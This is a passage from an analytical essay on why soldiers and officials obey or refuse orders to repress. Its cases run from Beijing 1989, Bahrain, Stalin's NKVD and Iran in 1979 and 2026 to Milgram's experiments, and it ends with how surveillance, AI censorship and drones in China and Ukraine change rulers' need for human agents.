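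Customers and workers put pressure on businesses at home. In Port Elizabeth, black residents boycotted white-owned shops from July 1985, and some shops lost most of their trade. White business leaders then lobbied the government on the boycotters' behalf and helped win the release of detained organisers. Strikes also made repression expensive for larger employers, since a mine or factory could not keep a skilled workforce if the police arrested its workers every few months. In September 1985 the chairman of Anglo American, the country's largest company, led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet leaders of the banned African National Congress, although Botha had opposed the meeting.

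Unlike the Reichsbank's officials, these businessmen did not withdraw their cooperation. They kept paying taxes, and during a miners' strike in 1987 Anglo American dismissed tens of thousands of workers. But the businessmen had begun to prepare for a future without apartheid, which made it easier for white voters and politicians to imagine a settlement.

Apartheid also continued for several years after the loans stopped. The government legalised the African National Congress only in 1990, after debt had strained the economy for more than four years. By then, the end of the Cold War had also removed the government's argument that it was holding back communism. The security forces had remained mostly loyal. The financial pressure probably brought negotiations forward, but it is hard to say by how much.

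### Officials who comply

Bureaucracies usually do what governments ask, even when asked to help with mass murder. The German state railway handled the transport of Jews to the death camps as ordinary business, with timetables, invoices and a reduced group fare for large transports. Each clerk did a small task that resembled the rest of his work, and did not have to shoot anyone or even see the camps.

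Officials in occupied countries complied too, often without sharing the occupiers' beliefs. In October 1940 nearly all Dutch civil servants signed declarations stating whether they were Jewish, and the Germans used these to dismiss those who were. Dutch officials kept excellent population registers, and one official, Jacob Lentz, designed an identity card that was unusually hard to forge. The Germans and their helpers killed about three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews.

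Belgium allows a comparison within one country. Officials in Brussels had earlier helped to register the city's Jews, but in June 1942 the mayors of greater Brussels refused to hand out the yellow stars that the Germans required Jews to wear. Antwerp's officials distributed them, and that August the city's police helped to round up Jews. The Germans deported about two-thirds of Antwerp's Jews but little more than a third of those in Brussels. Official refusal can't explain the whole gap, since Jews in Antwerp lived closer together and local antisemitic groups were stronger. But the gap suggests that local officials' help mattered a good deal to the Germans, who had few policemen of their own in Belgium.

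Even in Norway, where most teachers defied Quisling in 1942, the police arrested Jews for deportation that autumn. The teachers were protecting their own profession, knew that thousands of colleagues had made the same decision, and had parents on their side. The police's orders targeted about 2,000 people, a minority too small to organise a national protest. Governments that persecute a small group therefore have much less to fear from refusal than those that try to control everyone, because each official has less to do and fewer friends among the victims.

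The officials who refused Kapp had a lawful government to obey instead, as did the Soviet officers who sided with Yeltsin. A clerk whose superiors are still in place and whose orders come through the usual channels has no other government to obey. Nobody has compiled a dataset of civil servants' refusals comparable to NAVCO, so we can't say how often they refuse. Well-known cases probably make refusal seem more common than it is, since historians have little reason to write about an office that processed arrest warrants as ordered.

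### Income that needs few people

Strikers and taxpayers can pressure a ruler only if he needs their money. Suppose two governments each spend $10 billion a year, including $3 billion on their security forces. One raises everything from taxes on wages and local businesses, and the other gets $8 billion from gas exports and the rest from those taxes. If strikes cut tax revenue by 80%, the first government has $2 billion left and cannot fully pay its security forces. The second has $8.4 billion, so it can still pay its forces in full, although it may have to cut other spending, such as schools.

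Researchers disagree about how much resource income has protected autocrats. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that this comparison could mislead, because some oil exporters had been autocracies before they found oil. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that rising resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Neither study measured whether soldiers or officials refused orders. Even if oil doesn't create dictatorships, it can help an existing dictator survive a tax strike.

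A strike in the oilfields is much harder for a government to withstand. Iran's oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, and by the end of December they had cut output from nearly six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. The shah lost his main source of revenue and left the country in January. A few tens of thousands of oil workers did more damage to his finances than a much larger number of shopkeepers could have.

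Myanmar's generals had less to fear from such a strike, because much of their gas came from offshore fields that foreign companies operated with small crews. The French company Total and the American company Chevron announced in January 2022 that they would leave the country's largest gas project. South Africa had struggled to replace the banks that stopped lending to it, but in Myanmar a Thai state-controlled company that already owned a share of the project quickly took over from Total as operator, and the gas kept flowing.

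## Cases in which mass repression held

Rulers can use gas revenue to pay soldiers, but pay alone doesn't make soldiers shoot. Soldiers did shoot at large, mostly unarmed crowds in Beijing in 1989, Bahrain in 2011 and Iran in 2026. Stalin's secret police killed far more people without facing crowds. These cases can show what rulers did to make obedience more likely, but they are as selective as the famous refusals, so they can't show how often people obey orders to repress.

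### Beijing, 1989

On 18 May 1989, while students occupied Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian received a spoken order to bring troops into Beijing. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the best equipped in China. He relayed the order to his staff, then told his superiors that the protests were a political problem and that someone else should lead the operation. In a video of his court martial that became public in 2025, he said a commander who handled such a task badly could go down as a sinner in history. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

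Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused in private to lead his troops into Beijing more than two weeks before the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, so his superiors had time to replace him. Under a new commander, the 38th shot its way into the city from the west on the night of 3 June. Xu's superiors also had far more troops than they needed. China had 24 group armies and used units from about a dozen. If the operation needed ten of them, 15 would have had to refuse in order to stop it.

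Residents, rather than any general, had stopped an earlier attempt to reach Tiananmen Square, on 20 May 1989. They surrounded the army's trucks, argued with the soldiers and brought them food, and the commanders pulled back. For about the next ten days, officers kept the men in camps outside the city and taught them that they faced a counter-revolutionary rebellion. Reinforcements arrived from distant provinces. The troops who advanced on 3 June had orders to reach the square on time whatever stood in their way.

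Some troops still held back. One divisional commander, Xu Feng, reportedly kept his men circling the outskirts and claimed that his radio couldn't receive orders. That December a Hong Kong newspaper reported an internal military finding that about 110 officers had seriously breached discipline and 1,400 soldiers had dropped their weapons and run. If roughly 200,000 troops took part, as some historians estimate, less than 1% of them ran. The government admitted to a few hundred deaths, including soldiers, while outside estimates run from several hundred to a few thousand.

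### Bahrain, 2011

Bahrain's royal family is Sunni, while most Bahraini citizens are Shia. The family kept Shia almost entirely out of the army and recruited many policemen from Pakistan, Yemen, Syria and Jordan. A riot policeman from Pakistan had no relatives among the protesters, might not understand their chants, and owed his job and his right to live in Bahrain to the king.

Protesters occupied the Pearl Roundabout in Bahrain's capital, Manama, in February 2011. Police killed four people while clearing it on 17 February, and soldiers fired on marchers the next day. The government then temporarily withdrew its forces and offered talks, and the protesters returned. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates crossed into Bahrain. Two days later Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout for good. An inquiry appointed by the king counted 35 deaths up to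 mid-April, five of them among the security forces.

Chenoweth thinks Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain to prevent defections. The troops may well have reassured anyone who doubted that the king would survive, and they guarded important sites, which freed Bahraini units for other duties. But Bahrain's own forces had already fired on crowds in February, before any Saudi soldier arrived. Recruiting Sunnis probably did more to keep those forces obedient. A Sunni officer could expect to lose his post under a government chosen by the Shia majority, so he had reason to defend the king even if he disliked the shooting.

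### Terror that lasted for years

Stalin's terror required obedience for years, while a crackdown on a square may require it for only one night. The Soviet secret police, the NKVD, arrested about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938 and shot about 680,000, according to its own records. An order of July 1937 set regional quotas that totaled about 76,000 people to shoot and 193,000 to send to camps. Regional chiefs asked for higher quotas, and Moscow usually agreed.

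Quotas made shirking dangerous because they left a written record of it. If an NKVD chief shot 300 people against a quota of 1,000, his rivals could use the shortfall to accuse him of sheltering enemies. A policeman who is slow to respond to a demonstration can more easily make an excuse. Stalin also purged the NKVD itself. Two of its successive heads, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, were shot, and in 1939 their successor, Lavrenty Beria, dismissed more than a fifth of its operational officers. Each dismissal opened a post for a younger man who owed his career to the purge.

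The victims also had no chance to act together, because the police took them from their homes at night, a few at a time. A few willing agents can kill many people who are already in custody. In the spring of 1940, a small team led by the executioner Vasily Blokhin shot about 6,300 Polish prisoners in Kalinin in little more than a month. The team never faced a crowd, and nobody outside the prison could appeal to its members' consciences.

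The NKVD never refused on a scale that could have stopped the terror. Stalin halted the mass operations himself in November 1938, but he kept the camps and the deportations until he died in March 1953. His closest colleagues, several of whom had feared they would be next, freed more than a million prisoners within months and had Beria shot. The terror therefore lasted as long as Stalin wanted, but it depended heavily on him. It also weakened his army. He had removed about 35,000 officers by the end of 1938, and the army performed badly when it invaded Finland a year later.

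North Korea has kept up mass repression through three rulers since 1948. Its government classifies families by their supposed loyalty across generations, reserves the best posts for those it trusts, and has several security agencies watch one another. The regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Kim Jong Un, the third ruler, had his uncle executed in 2013, so he evidently still considered insiders a danger.

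### Iran in 1979 and 2026

The Iranian army's collapse in 1979 is among the best-known refusals. It followed a year of protests and strikes, in which conscripts faced crowds from their own towns, and the shah's departure from the country on 16 January. On 9 February air force technicians in Tehran mutinied, and armed civilians joined them. Two days later the generals declared the army neutral and ordered their troops back to barracks. The Iranian researcher Emadeddin Baghi later counted about 2,800 people killed in the revolution.

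The Islamic Republic's forces killed more people than that in a few days in January 2026. Protests began in Tehran's Grand Bazaar in late December, after the currency fell to about 1.4 million rials to the dollar. They spread to more than 400 cities, according to Heiran-Nia, a political scientist in Iran. The government cut the internet and telephone lines on 8 January. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes massacres across the country on that day and the next. The protests were much smaller between 11 and 13 January, according to the *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*.

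The number of dead is still disputed. Euronews (2026) reported that the Interior Ministry and a state foundation for martyrs' families gave the official figure of 3,117 on state television and said that 2,427 were civilians and security forces. The foundation called the rest "terrorists" and "rioters". Days earlier, an Iranian official had put the toll at 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Death toll dispute deepens as Iran says 5,000 died in protests*.

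HRANA's *The Crimson Winter*, a report by a US-based activist news agency on the first fifty days, confirms 7,007 deaths. The dead were 6,488 adult protesters, 236 children, 76 other civilians and 207 members of the military and government forces. Another 11,744 cases were under review, which would bring the total to 18,751 if all were confirmed. NIAC's *A Name-Based Reckoning*, an analysis by an Iranian-American organisation, notes that HRANA published the names of 4,555 of the dead. Outsiders can check those names, which makes this count much stronger than a total without names.

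The highest estimates have weaker support. Iran International, an opposition television channel based abroad, reported more than 36,500 deaths on 8 and 9 January alone, citing documents and sources that Al-Monitor (2026) could not immediately verify. Time magazine reported around 30,000, partly from hospital records. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) argues that the government's totals lack credibility because of its past record. The Norway-based group found that official figures had covered an average of 12% of the executions it recorded over the previous five years. Scaling up the official death toll of 3,117 by the same ratio gives about 26,000, but there is no good reason to think the state hides street killings and executions at the same rate. HRANA's 7,007 is best read as a minimum.

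On any of these counts, enough people carried out the orders. In RUSI's *Iran's troubled regime cracks down hard as Trump ratchets up pressure* (2026), H. A. Hellyer, an analyst at a British defence institute, saw no serious defections among the elite or the security forces "as of yet" on 10 January. Twelve days later, QOSHE's *How the Iranian Regime Breaks* (2026), a copy of a Foreign Affairs essay, reported that no member of the elite had objected to the killings and that reformists and hardliners had worked together to suppress the protests.

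The shah's officials and officers could start new lives abroad, but Iran's current leaders have more provincial backgrounds and almost no friendly country to flee to, according to a speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). He described their outlook as "kill or be killed". He also said the regime had purged itself repeatedly over two decades, until no insiders like Boris Yeltsin were left to break away. The events of 1979 gave these men another reason not to stand aside, because revolutionary courts began executing the shah's generals within days of the army's declaration of neutrality. Unlike Paine's professional general, Iran's commanders have little reason to expect a future under the next government.

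The forces were also different. The shah relied on a large conscript army, while Khamenei could use the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, its volunteer militia the Basij, the police and the intelligence services. Middle East Forum's *Why Iran Is Not Repeating 1979* describes these as overlapping organisations with redundant chains of command and members vetted for ideology. Iran still has a regular army, and a RUSI analyst writing in The Insider thought its fragmentation could be the greatest risk to the authorities, because it has never been as loyal as the Guards. The authorities avoided testing the army's loyalty by leaving most of the killing to more reliable forces.

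The two years differ less than they seem to. The shah's troops also fired on crowds for months before they gave way, while the protests of 2026 lasted about two weeks before the massacres emptied the streets. Nobody knows how the Guards would have behaved after a year of strikes. Small refusals would also have been very hard to detect during a communications blackout. According to Fox News' *Iranian soldier sentenced to death for refusing to fire on protesters*, a group called the Iran Human Rights Society reported that a young soldier, Javid Khales, had been sentenced to death for refusing to fire. The US State Department condemned the sentence but cited only "reports" (Iran International, *US condemns death sentence for Iranian soldier who refused to fire*, 2026), so its statement is not independent confirmation. If the case is real, there were probably others, although too few to hinder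 the crackdown.

The regime's cohesion faced a harder test when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed Ali Khamenei on the first day. One of their aims was to create the conditions for Iranians to overthrow the regime. Khamenei's death might have led waverers to defect all at once, but it did not. The regime had prepared by decentralising its structures, according to *Iran* (2026), an article in *Politique étrangère*, and it named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor. *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi and Myre, 2026) found it taking an even harder line in August.

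Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* reported that by November nobody had seen or heard Mojtaba Khamenei in public since the war began, and that six men, most of them current or former commanders, were making the main decisions. The Basij gave rifles to loyalists and staged nightly rallies in the squares where protesters might have gathered, and the authorities had executed nearly 700 people that year. Bombing may have helped hold the regime together, because a soldier who would abandon an unpopular ruler may not want to abandon a country under attack. The war therefore doesn't show how the same forces would behave if their leader died in peacetime.

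### Regimes born in violent revolution

Iran's cohesion fits a wider pattern. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found that 71% of autocracies that began in violent social revolutions lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. The revolutionary regimes they studied included the Soviet Union, China, Cuba and Iran.

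Their explanation is that a radical revolution provokes war, at home or abroad. If the new regime survives, the war leaves it with a leadership that has fought together, security forces that the revolutionaries built, and few independent organisations that could shelter an opposition. Officers who helped create a regime are much less likely to be indifferent to its fall. Mohsen Rezaei, one of Iran's six leaders in 2026, took command of the Revolutionary Guards at 27, during the war with Iraq in the 1980s, and Ahmad Vahidi, another of the six, was his deputy.

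Only about twenty regimes fit the definition, so the percentages rest on few cases. War may not explain all of these regimes' strength, since a revolutionary party that wins a civil war was probably well organised beforehand. The effect can also wear off as the revolutionary generation dies. The men who sent the army into Beijing in 1989 had fought in China's revolution, but the Soviet officials who attempted a coup in 1991 were born after their country's revolution, and they couldn't get the army, the KGB and the interior ministry's troops to attack the Russian parliament building.

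### Why ordinary people obey

Rulers can also use agents who are neither veterans nor believers, because many people follow harmful orders from an authority they regard as legitimate. The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested this at Yale in the early 1960s. He told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the last switch, labeled 450 volts.

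In Milgram's experiments, obedience depended heavily on what other people did. In one variation, the volunteer sat beside two of Milgram's assistants, who posed as volunteers. One assistant refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only four of the 40 real volunteers continued to the maximum shock. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed fully, and some gave weaker shocks than they reported.

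A threshold model would predict the fall from 65% to 10% if most people will refuse once two others have. One refusal may not be enough. In a 2009 study, Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of 40 volunteers, 28 were ready to continue past that point, as were 19 of 30 who had watched another person refuse. But that person refused at 90 volts, before the victim had demanded to stop, so the volunteers may have thought the refuser oversensitive.

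Later research has weakened Milgram's own account of why people obeyed. Gina Perry, who studied his archive, found that the experimenter often departed from the script to press people to continue and that many volunteers had suspected a trick. In a 2020 reanalysis, she and colleagues found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that volunteers continued because they identified with the scientific project, and that they tended to resist when told they had no choice. If they are right, belief in the cause matters more to a ruler than the habit of taking orders. Volunteers at Yale could walk out without risking prison, so the experiments probably understate how many people would obey a government.

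The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of nearly 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg, few of whom were committed Nazis. On 13 July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish village of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. The battalion shot around 1,500 people that day. Browning estimates that 10–20% of the men assigned to the shooting avoided it, either at the start or after killing for a while. By late 1943 the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and had put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

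Trapp did not punish those who stepped out, so fear of punishment can't explain why the others stayed. Browning attributed much of their behaviour to conformity, since a man who stepped out risked looking weak and left his comrades to do work they hated. His evidence came mainly from interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s, when they could still face prosecution and had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Daniel Goldhagen, who used the same records, argued in 1996 that Browning had believed too much of this testimony and that the men killed because they shared a murderous antisemitism. Browning accepted that antisemitism mattered but doubted that it was the whole explanation. Stefan Kühl, a sociologist, has since argued that organisations can make people with different motives do the same thing.

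Trapp's offer shows that letting people refuse can protect an operation. The men who stepped out stopped being a problem for him, and they didn't criticize the order, because they asked to be excused on the grounds that they felt too weak to shoot. The army officers in Dhaka in 2024 objected to the shooting itself, in front of their colleagues. The same number of refusals can therefore have very different effects, depending on whether others take them as admissions of weakness or as criticism of the order.

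### Methods of preventing refusal

Rulers have used several methods to prevent refusal, often together, and every one of them has a price.

| Method | Example | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological or ethnic recruitment | Iran's Revolutionary Guards, Bahrain's Sunni army | The excluded groups have little reason to support the ruler |
| Parallel forces | Iran's Guards, Basij, police and regular army | Several forces to pay, whose commanders may compete |
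| Foreign troops | Saudi forces in Bahrain | The ally can withdraw them or ask for something in return |
| Purges | The NKVD, General Xu | Skilled people go, and the survivors fear that they are next |
| Shared guilt | Units from about a dozen armies in Beijing | Officers who expect a trial also have reason to block a peaceful exit for the ruler |
| Distance from local people | Provincial soldiers in Beijing, foreign policemen in Bahrain | The troops know little about the place they control |
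| Cutting communications | Iran from 8 January 2026 | Businesses and officials lose their connections too |

Recruitment and shared guilt change what agents want or what they have to lose. Cutting communications can work even if agents' feelings stay the same, because they may never learn that others have refused. A shutdown is useful in a crisis of a few days, but keeping the whole country offline for months does lasting damage to the economy. Recruitment takes years and must come before the crisis, so the shah couldn't have built a force like the Revolutionary Guard in the autumn of 1978.

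Some methods also work against each other. A ruler who purges his officers can't easily persuade the rest that loyalty will keep them safe. Parallel forces may watch one another, but if one openly refuses orders, another force that dislikes the ruler has an ally. This may partly explain why the statistics on divided armies are mixed.

### What "hard to sustain" can mean

These cases rule out the strongest version of the consent theory, in which soldiers will sooner or later refuse to kill their fellow citizens. A ruler who prepares well can repress a population for decades. But his survival is weak evidence that he was safe. Iran's forces put down large protest waves in 2009, 2019, 2022 and 2026. If they had only a 90% chance of obeying each time, the regime would still have had a 66% chance of surviving all four waves. Its record is therefore compatible with a serious risk in each crisis.

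Iran's leaders face the same problem again with fewer resources. The economy was 10% smaller in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?* reports inflation of 89.8%. Scattered protests have averaged about 80 a month since the April ceasefire and reached 130 in September, according to *Iran's new AI surveillance network raises fears of crackdown* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), though the article appeared in an outlet hostile to the regime and gives no source for those counts. Arab News' *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands of angry, embittered* (2026) reports that hardliners were confident in June that they could stop any unrest by force. They may be right, since the January massacres presumably deter many people. But *Survival Is Not Strength* (Mina, 2026) separates the question of whether the regime survived from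 whether it has become stronger or more legitimate.

Mass repression is hard to sustain in the sense that it is burdensome and risky. The ruler has to keep securing loyalty, often by giving up competence, money or independence from a foreign ally. He needs enough of it in every crisis, because a single failure may be enough for his opponents to succeed. Stalin and the Kims sustained repression despite these difficulties, but the difficulties are a reason to expect that fewer rulers attempt it, and fewer keep it up, than would if loyalty were easy to secure.

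## What surveillance and automation have changed so far

Digital surveillance might let a ruler use fewer agents, and so have fewer people to keep loyal. China's government has used it long enough for researchers to begin checking whether it does.

Suppose 100 officers can watch 1,000 dissidents, and new software doubles the number each officer can watch. The government can dismiss 50 officers and still watch the same 1,000 people, so the software replaces agents who might one day have refused orders. Or it can keep all 100 officers and watch 2,000 people, which increases repression but leaves the government relying on as many agents as before.

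### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese police prevent unrest. From nearly three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they picked out 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest from GDELT, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports.

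Police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after local unrest. Places with more unrest would therefore tend to own more of it, which could make it look useless in a simple comparison. The researchers used the weather to avoid this problem. When there is unrest somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder or rain affect whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture, the level of government below a province. The researchers compared how strongly the weather affected unrest in prefectures that had already bought different amounts of facial recognition technology.

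Weather that favoured unrest produced less of it where the police had more facial recognition technology. An increase of one standard deviation in that technology cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have caused eight extra incidents caused six. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made little difference.

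Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition are not random, and a prefecture that buys it may be better governed in other ways. Better governance is a less likely explanation because the researchers found no clear effect when hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies bought the technology. The main estimate is fairly uncertain, and in some versions it is significant only at the 10% level. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as a threatened boycott, so the study can't show how facial recognition would affect a crowd of a million people.

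Beraja and colleagues also found some sign that technology was replacing police. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. But hiring fewer officers doesn't necessarily shrink the force. The average prefecture hired about 59 police a year. If, for example, one prefecture cut that to 50 while 40 officers retired, its force would still grow by ten. The shift to desk jobs may matter as much as the drop in hiring. An analyst can help the police find an organiser before a march, but a force with fewer patrol officers has fewer people to clear the street if the march goes ahead.

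### Databases and arrests

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) studies an earlier system, the Golden Shield Project, which China's police ministry proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

In Xu's theory, as in Kuran's account, people's hidden opinions are a problem for rulers. A dictator who can't tell his most determined opponents from mildly discontented people has to buy everyone off with welfare and public services. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest.

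To test this, Xu compared counties in about 40 prefectures that had finished the first phase by 2005 with counties in about 280 that had not. Afterwards the first group spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security, depending on the statistical method, and its spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The second phase added street cameras. Xu found that the number of political prisoners recorded by a US congressional commission nearly doubled in the 660 pilot counties relative to other counties.

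In absolute terms the rise was small, at about one extra prisoner a year for every ten counties, or some 60 to 70 across all the pilots. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or people may have learned to hide from the cameras.

The Golden Shield seems mainly to have made police more effective. Spending on the police rose, when it should have fallen if the system had mostly replaced them. But the rise may include equipment costs, and the spending data stop in 2007, only two years after the first phase ended. Xu suggests that digital surveillance needs fewer human agents and makes rulers less dependent on soldiers, but does not test either idea.

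The suggestion about soldiers matters more for refusal. A government that arrests 60 organisers one at a time seldom has to order troops to fire on a crowd, so it seldom risks their refusing. Surveillance can therefore protect a ruler from his soldiers' refusal without replacing any of them.

Cameras may also damage public goodwill toward a ruler less than spies do. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital surveillance was less likely than in-person spying to lower their trust in other people or their belief in the regime's legitimacy. But Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that the effect of surveillance on everyday obedience fades as citizens get used to being watched and reassess the risk of breaking a rule.

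### Informers and party workers

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and organisation, although technology has greatly strengthened it. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, he estimated that ordinary informers make up 0.7–1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. This estimate excludes the more specialised informers whom the police also recruit.

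Pei drew on the yearbooks published by most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions. These summarize what local departments achieved each year and sometimes disclose sensitive details. He calls the national total a rough estimate. Counties proud of a large network may be more likely to mention it, which would make the total too high, while the most secretive counties may not mention theirs at all.

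On these figures, China has one informer for every 91 to 143 people. The Stasi had one for every 85, so decades of new technology have not made informers obsolete. Most of them do fairly mild work, however. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3% of the information they provide is about "enemies" such as dissidents or followers of the banned Falun Gong movement. The government uses the rest to learn what is going on in society and where trouble may be developing.

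China has far fewer secret police for its size than East Germany had. Pei calculates that it would need about 8.5 million to match the Stasi's ratio, but its entire uniformed police force has only about 2 million. Technology may explain part of the difference, but Pei attributes much of it to the Communist Party's ability to make universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies share the work. Local governments also pay "grid attendants", who each patrol an area of about 1,000 people and report problems through a phone app. Covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million of them.

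Watching someone closely takes a lot of labour. Pei estimates that the authorities have blacklisted between 7.3 and 12.7 million people. Around sensitive dates, they may assign a team of five to one important target. Assigning such teams to 1% of the people on the list would take between 365,000 and 635,000 watchers. Pei thinks a long slump could overwhelm the system if it drove another 1% of the population to protest.

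Officials also have to decide what to do with the information. Protests against Covid lockdowns broke out on a Saturday in late 2022, when many officials were off duty, and officials in Shanghai waited for instructions from Beijing. Pei told Cheung that this lost the government a lot of time.

Pei acknowledges that the details of the high-tech system are secret, so he could measure the informers much better than the software. He may also underrate the software. He told Cheung that masks and hats make it very hard for cameras to recognise faces, but in 2020 a Chinese company claimed its system could identify people wearing masks.

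Evidence from Xinjiang supports his main point. China's government has used surveillance more heavily there than anywhere else, mostly against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. While cameras and checkpoints were going in, the region also advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016, according to a count by the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold.

Xinjiang's police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data from many sources and flags people as suspicious. According to a leaked government bulletin that journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to camps. The state needed staff to find, question and guard these people, so the software created a lot of work for humans.

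### Censors, translators and judges

Machines have taken over much more of the work of censorship. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), human reviewers once checked posts on Chinese websites, but platforms such as WeChat and Weibo adopted AI because manual review could not keep up with the country's internet users, who numbered 1.05 billion by 2023. If each user posted once a day and a reviewer could check 5,000 posts in a shift, reading everything would take 210,000 reviewers a day. Much of what the software does is therefore work that nobody did before.

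Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for an Australian think tank, found that automated systems delete banned material within seconds. They also studied more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and concluded that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement, though they expect that need to shrink. For now, a Chinese national standard issued in 2025 also creates work for people by requiring companies that offer generative AI services to manually check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data.

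In a different paper titled *AI-tocracy*, Cao and Li compared a commercial censorship system with human censors and found that their decisions differed notably. The system was most useful for profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which human censors could hardly have done.

The evidence on how many censors have lost their jobs is thin. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked set of 133,000 items that instruct language models how to sort posts into 38 categories. Its origin is unknown, and it can't show whether anyone cut staff, though some analysts took it as a sign that AI was replacing a system that had needed thousands of human censors.

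Replacing human monitors with software may matter most for languages that few police officers speak. Ryan and colleagues report that China's government is developing, and in some cases testing, AI systems that monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. A human monitor who knows one of these languages well often comes from the community that speaks it, and may have relatives there. Even if the software replaces only a few thousand people, they may be the ones most likely to overlook something on purpose.

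The government is also encouraging courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences. A human judge can still reject a recommendation, but this may be a weak safeguard. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing and similar work, including the one in Xinjiang and others in Russia, Israel and the United States. It found that human oversight was ineffective when users did not comply with it. An official who approves every recommendation still takes part in repression but no longer considers whether to refuse.

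### Machines that use force

The US Air Force said in 2011 that it took 168 people to keep one Predator, a large armed drone, in the air for 24 hours, including mechanics and the analysts who studied its video. The small exploding drones that both sides use in Ukraine need far fewer people, typically a team of two to four, one of whom steers by video. Since about 2024, some of these drones have been able to follow a target by themselves over the last few hundred metres, once the pilot has chosen it, so they can still hit it if the enemy jams the radio link.

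Software has begun to reduce the size of drone crews. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian soldiers were using software that let several drones coordinate an attack among themselves, though people still decided what to attack. A mission needed a crew of three with the software, compared with nine without it.

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using armed ground robots and drones but no infantry. Soldiers drove the robots remotely, and others had to bring them to the front, charge their batteries and repair them.

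Demonstrations have gone further than this, but under much easier conditions. In a US military exercise in 2021, one operator directed a swarm of 130 drones. In an exercise in Cambodia in 2024, a Chinese soldier remotely controlled a robot dog with a rifle on its back. Neither exercise shows how many people it would take to keep such machines working for weeks in a hostile city.

Police in several countries have used drones on protesters, mostly to film them or drop tear gas. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Governments have also killed their own citizens with armed drones in civil wars, as Ethiopia's government did in Tigray. People flew the drones in these cases, and any of the operators could have refused.

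But the Beijing residents who argued with soldiers in the street in May 1989 could not have argued with a three-person drone crew at a screen several kilometres away. The crew can kill people in a square from there, but clearing the square, searching flats and guarding prisoners would still take police or soldiers on the ground.

### Protesters' tools and internet shutdowns

Digital tools have helped protesters too. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with it. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and had been sharing videos of politicians' children living in luxury. The ban angered them further, and many bypassed it or used platforms that still worked. On 8 September police killed 19 protesters. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next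 day.

Protesters then used Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, to debate who should lead the country. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, came first in a poll there and became interim prime minister. Thaler writes that Nepal selected her through the poll, which overstates its role. Fewer than 10,000 people voted, in a country of about 30 million, and the president appointed her after talks that involved the army chief. But the poll let a movement without formal leaders agree on a candidate within days.

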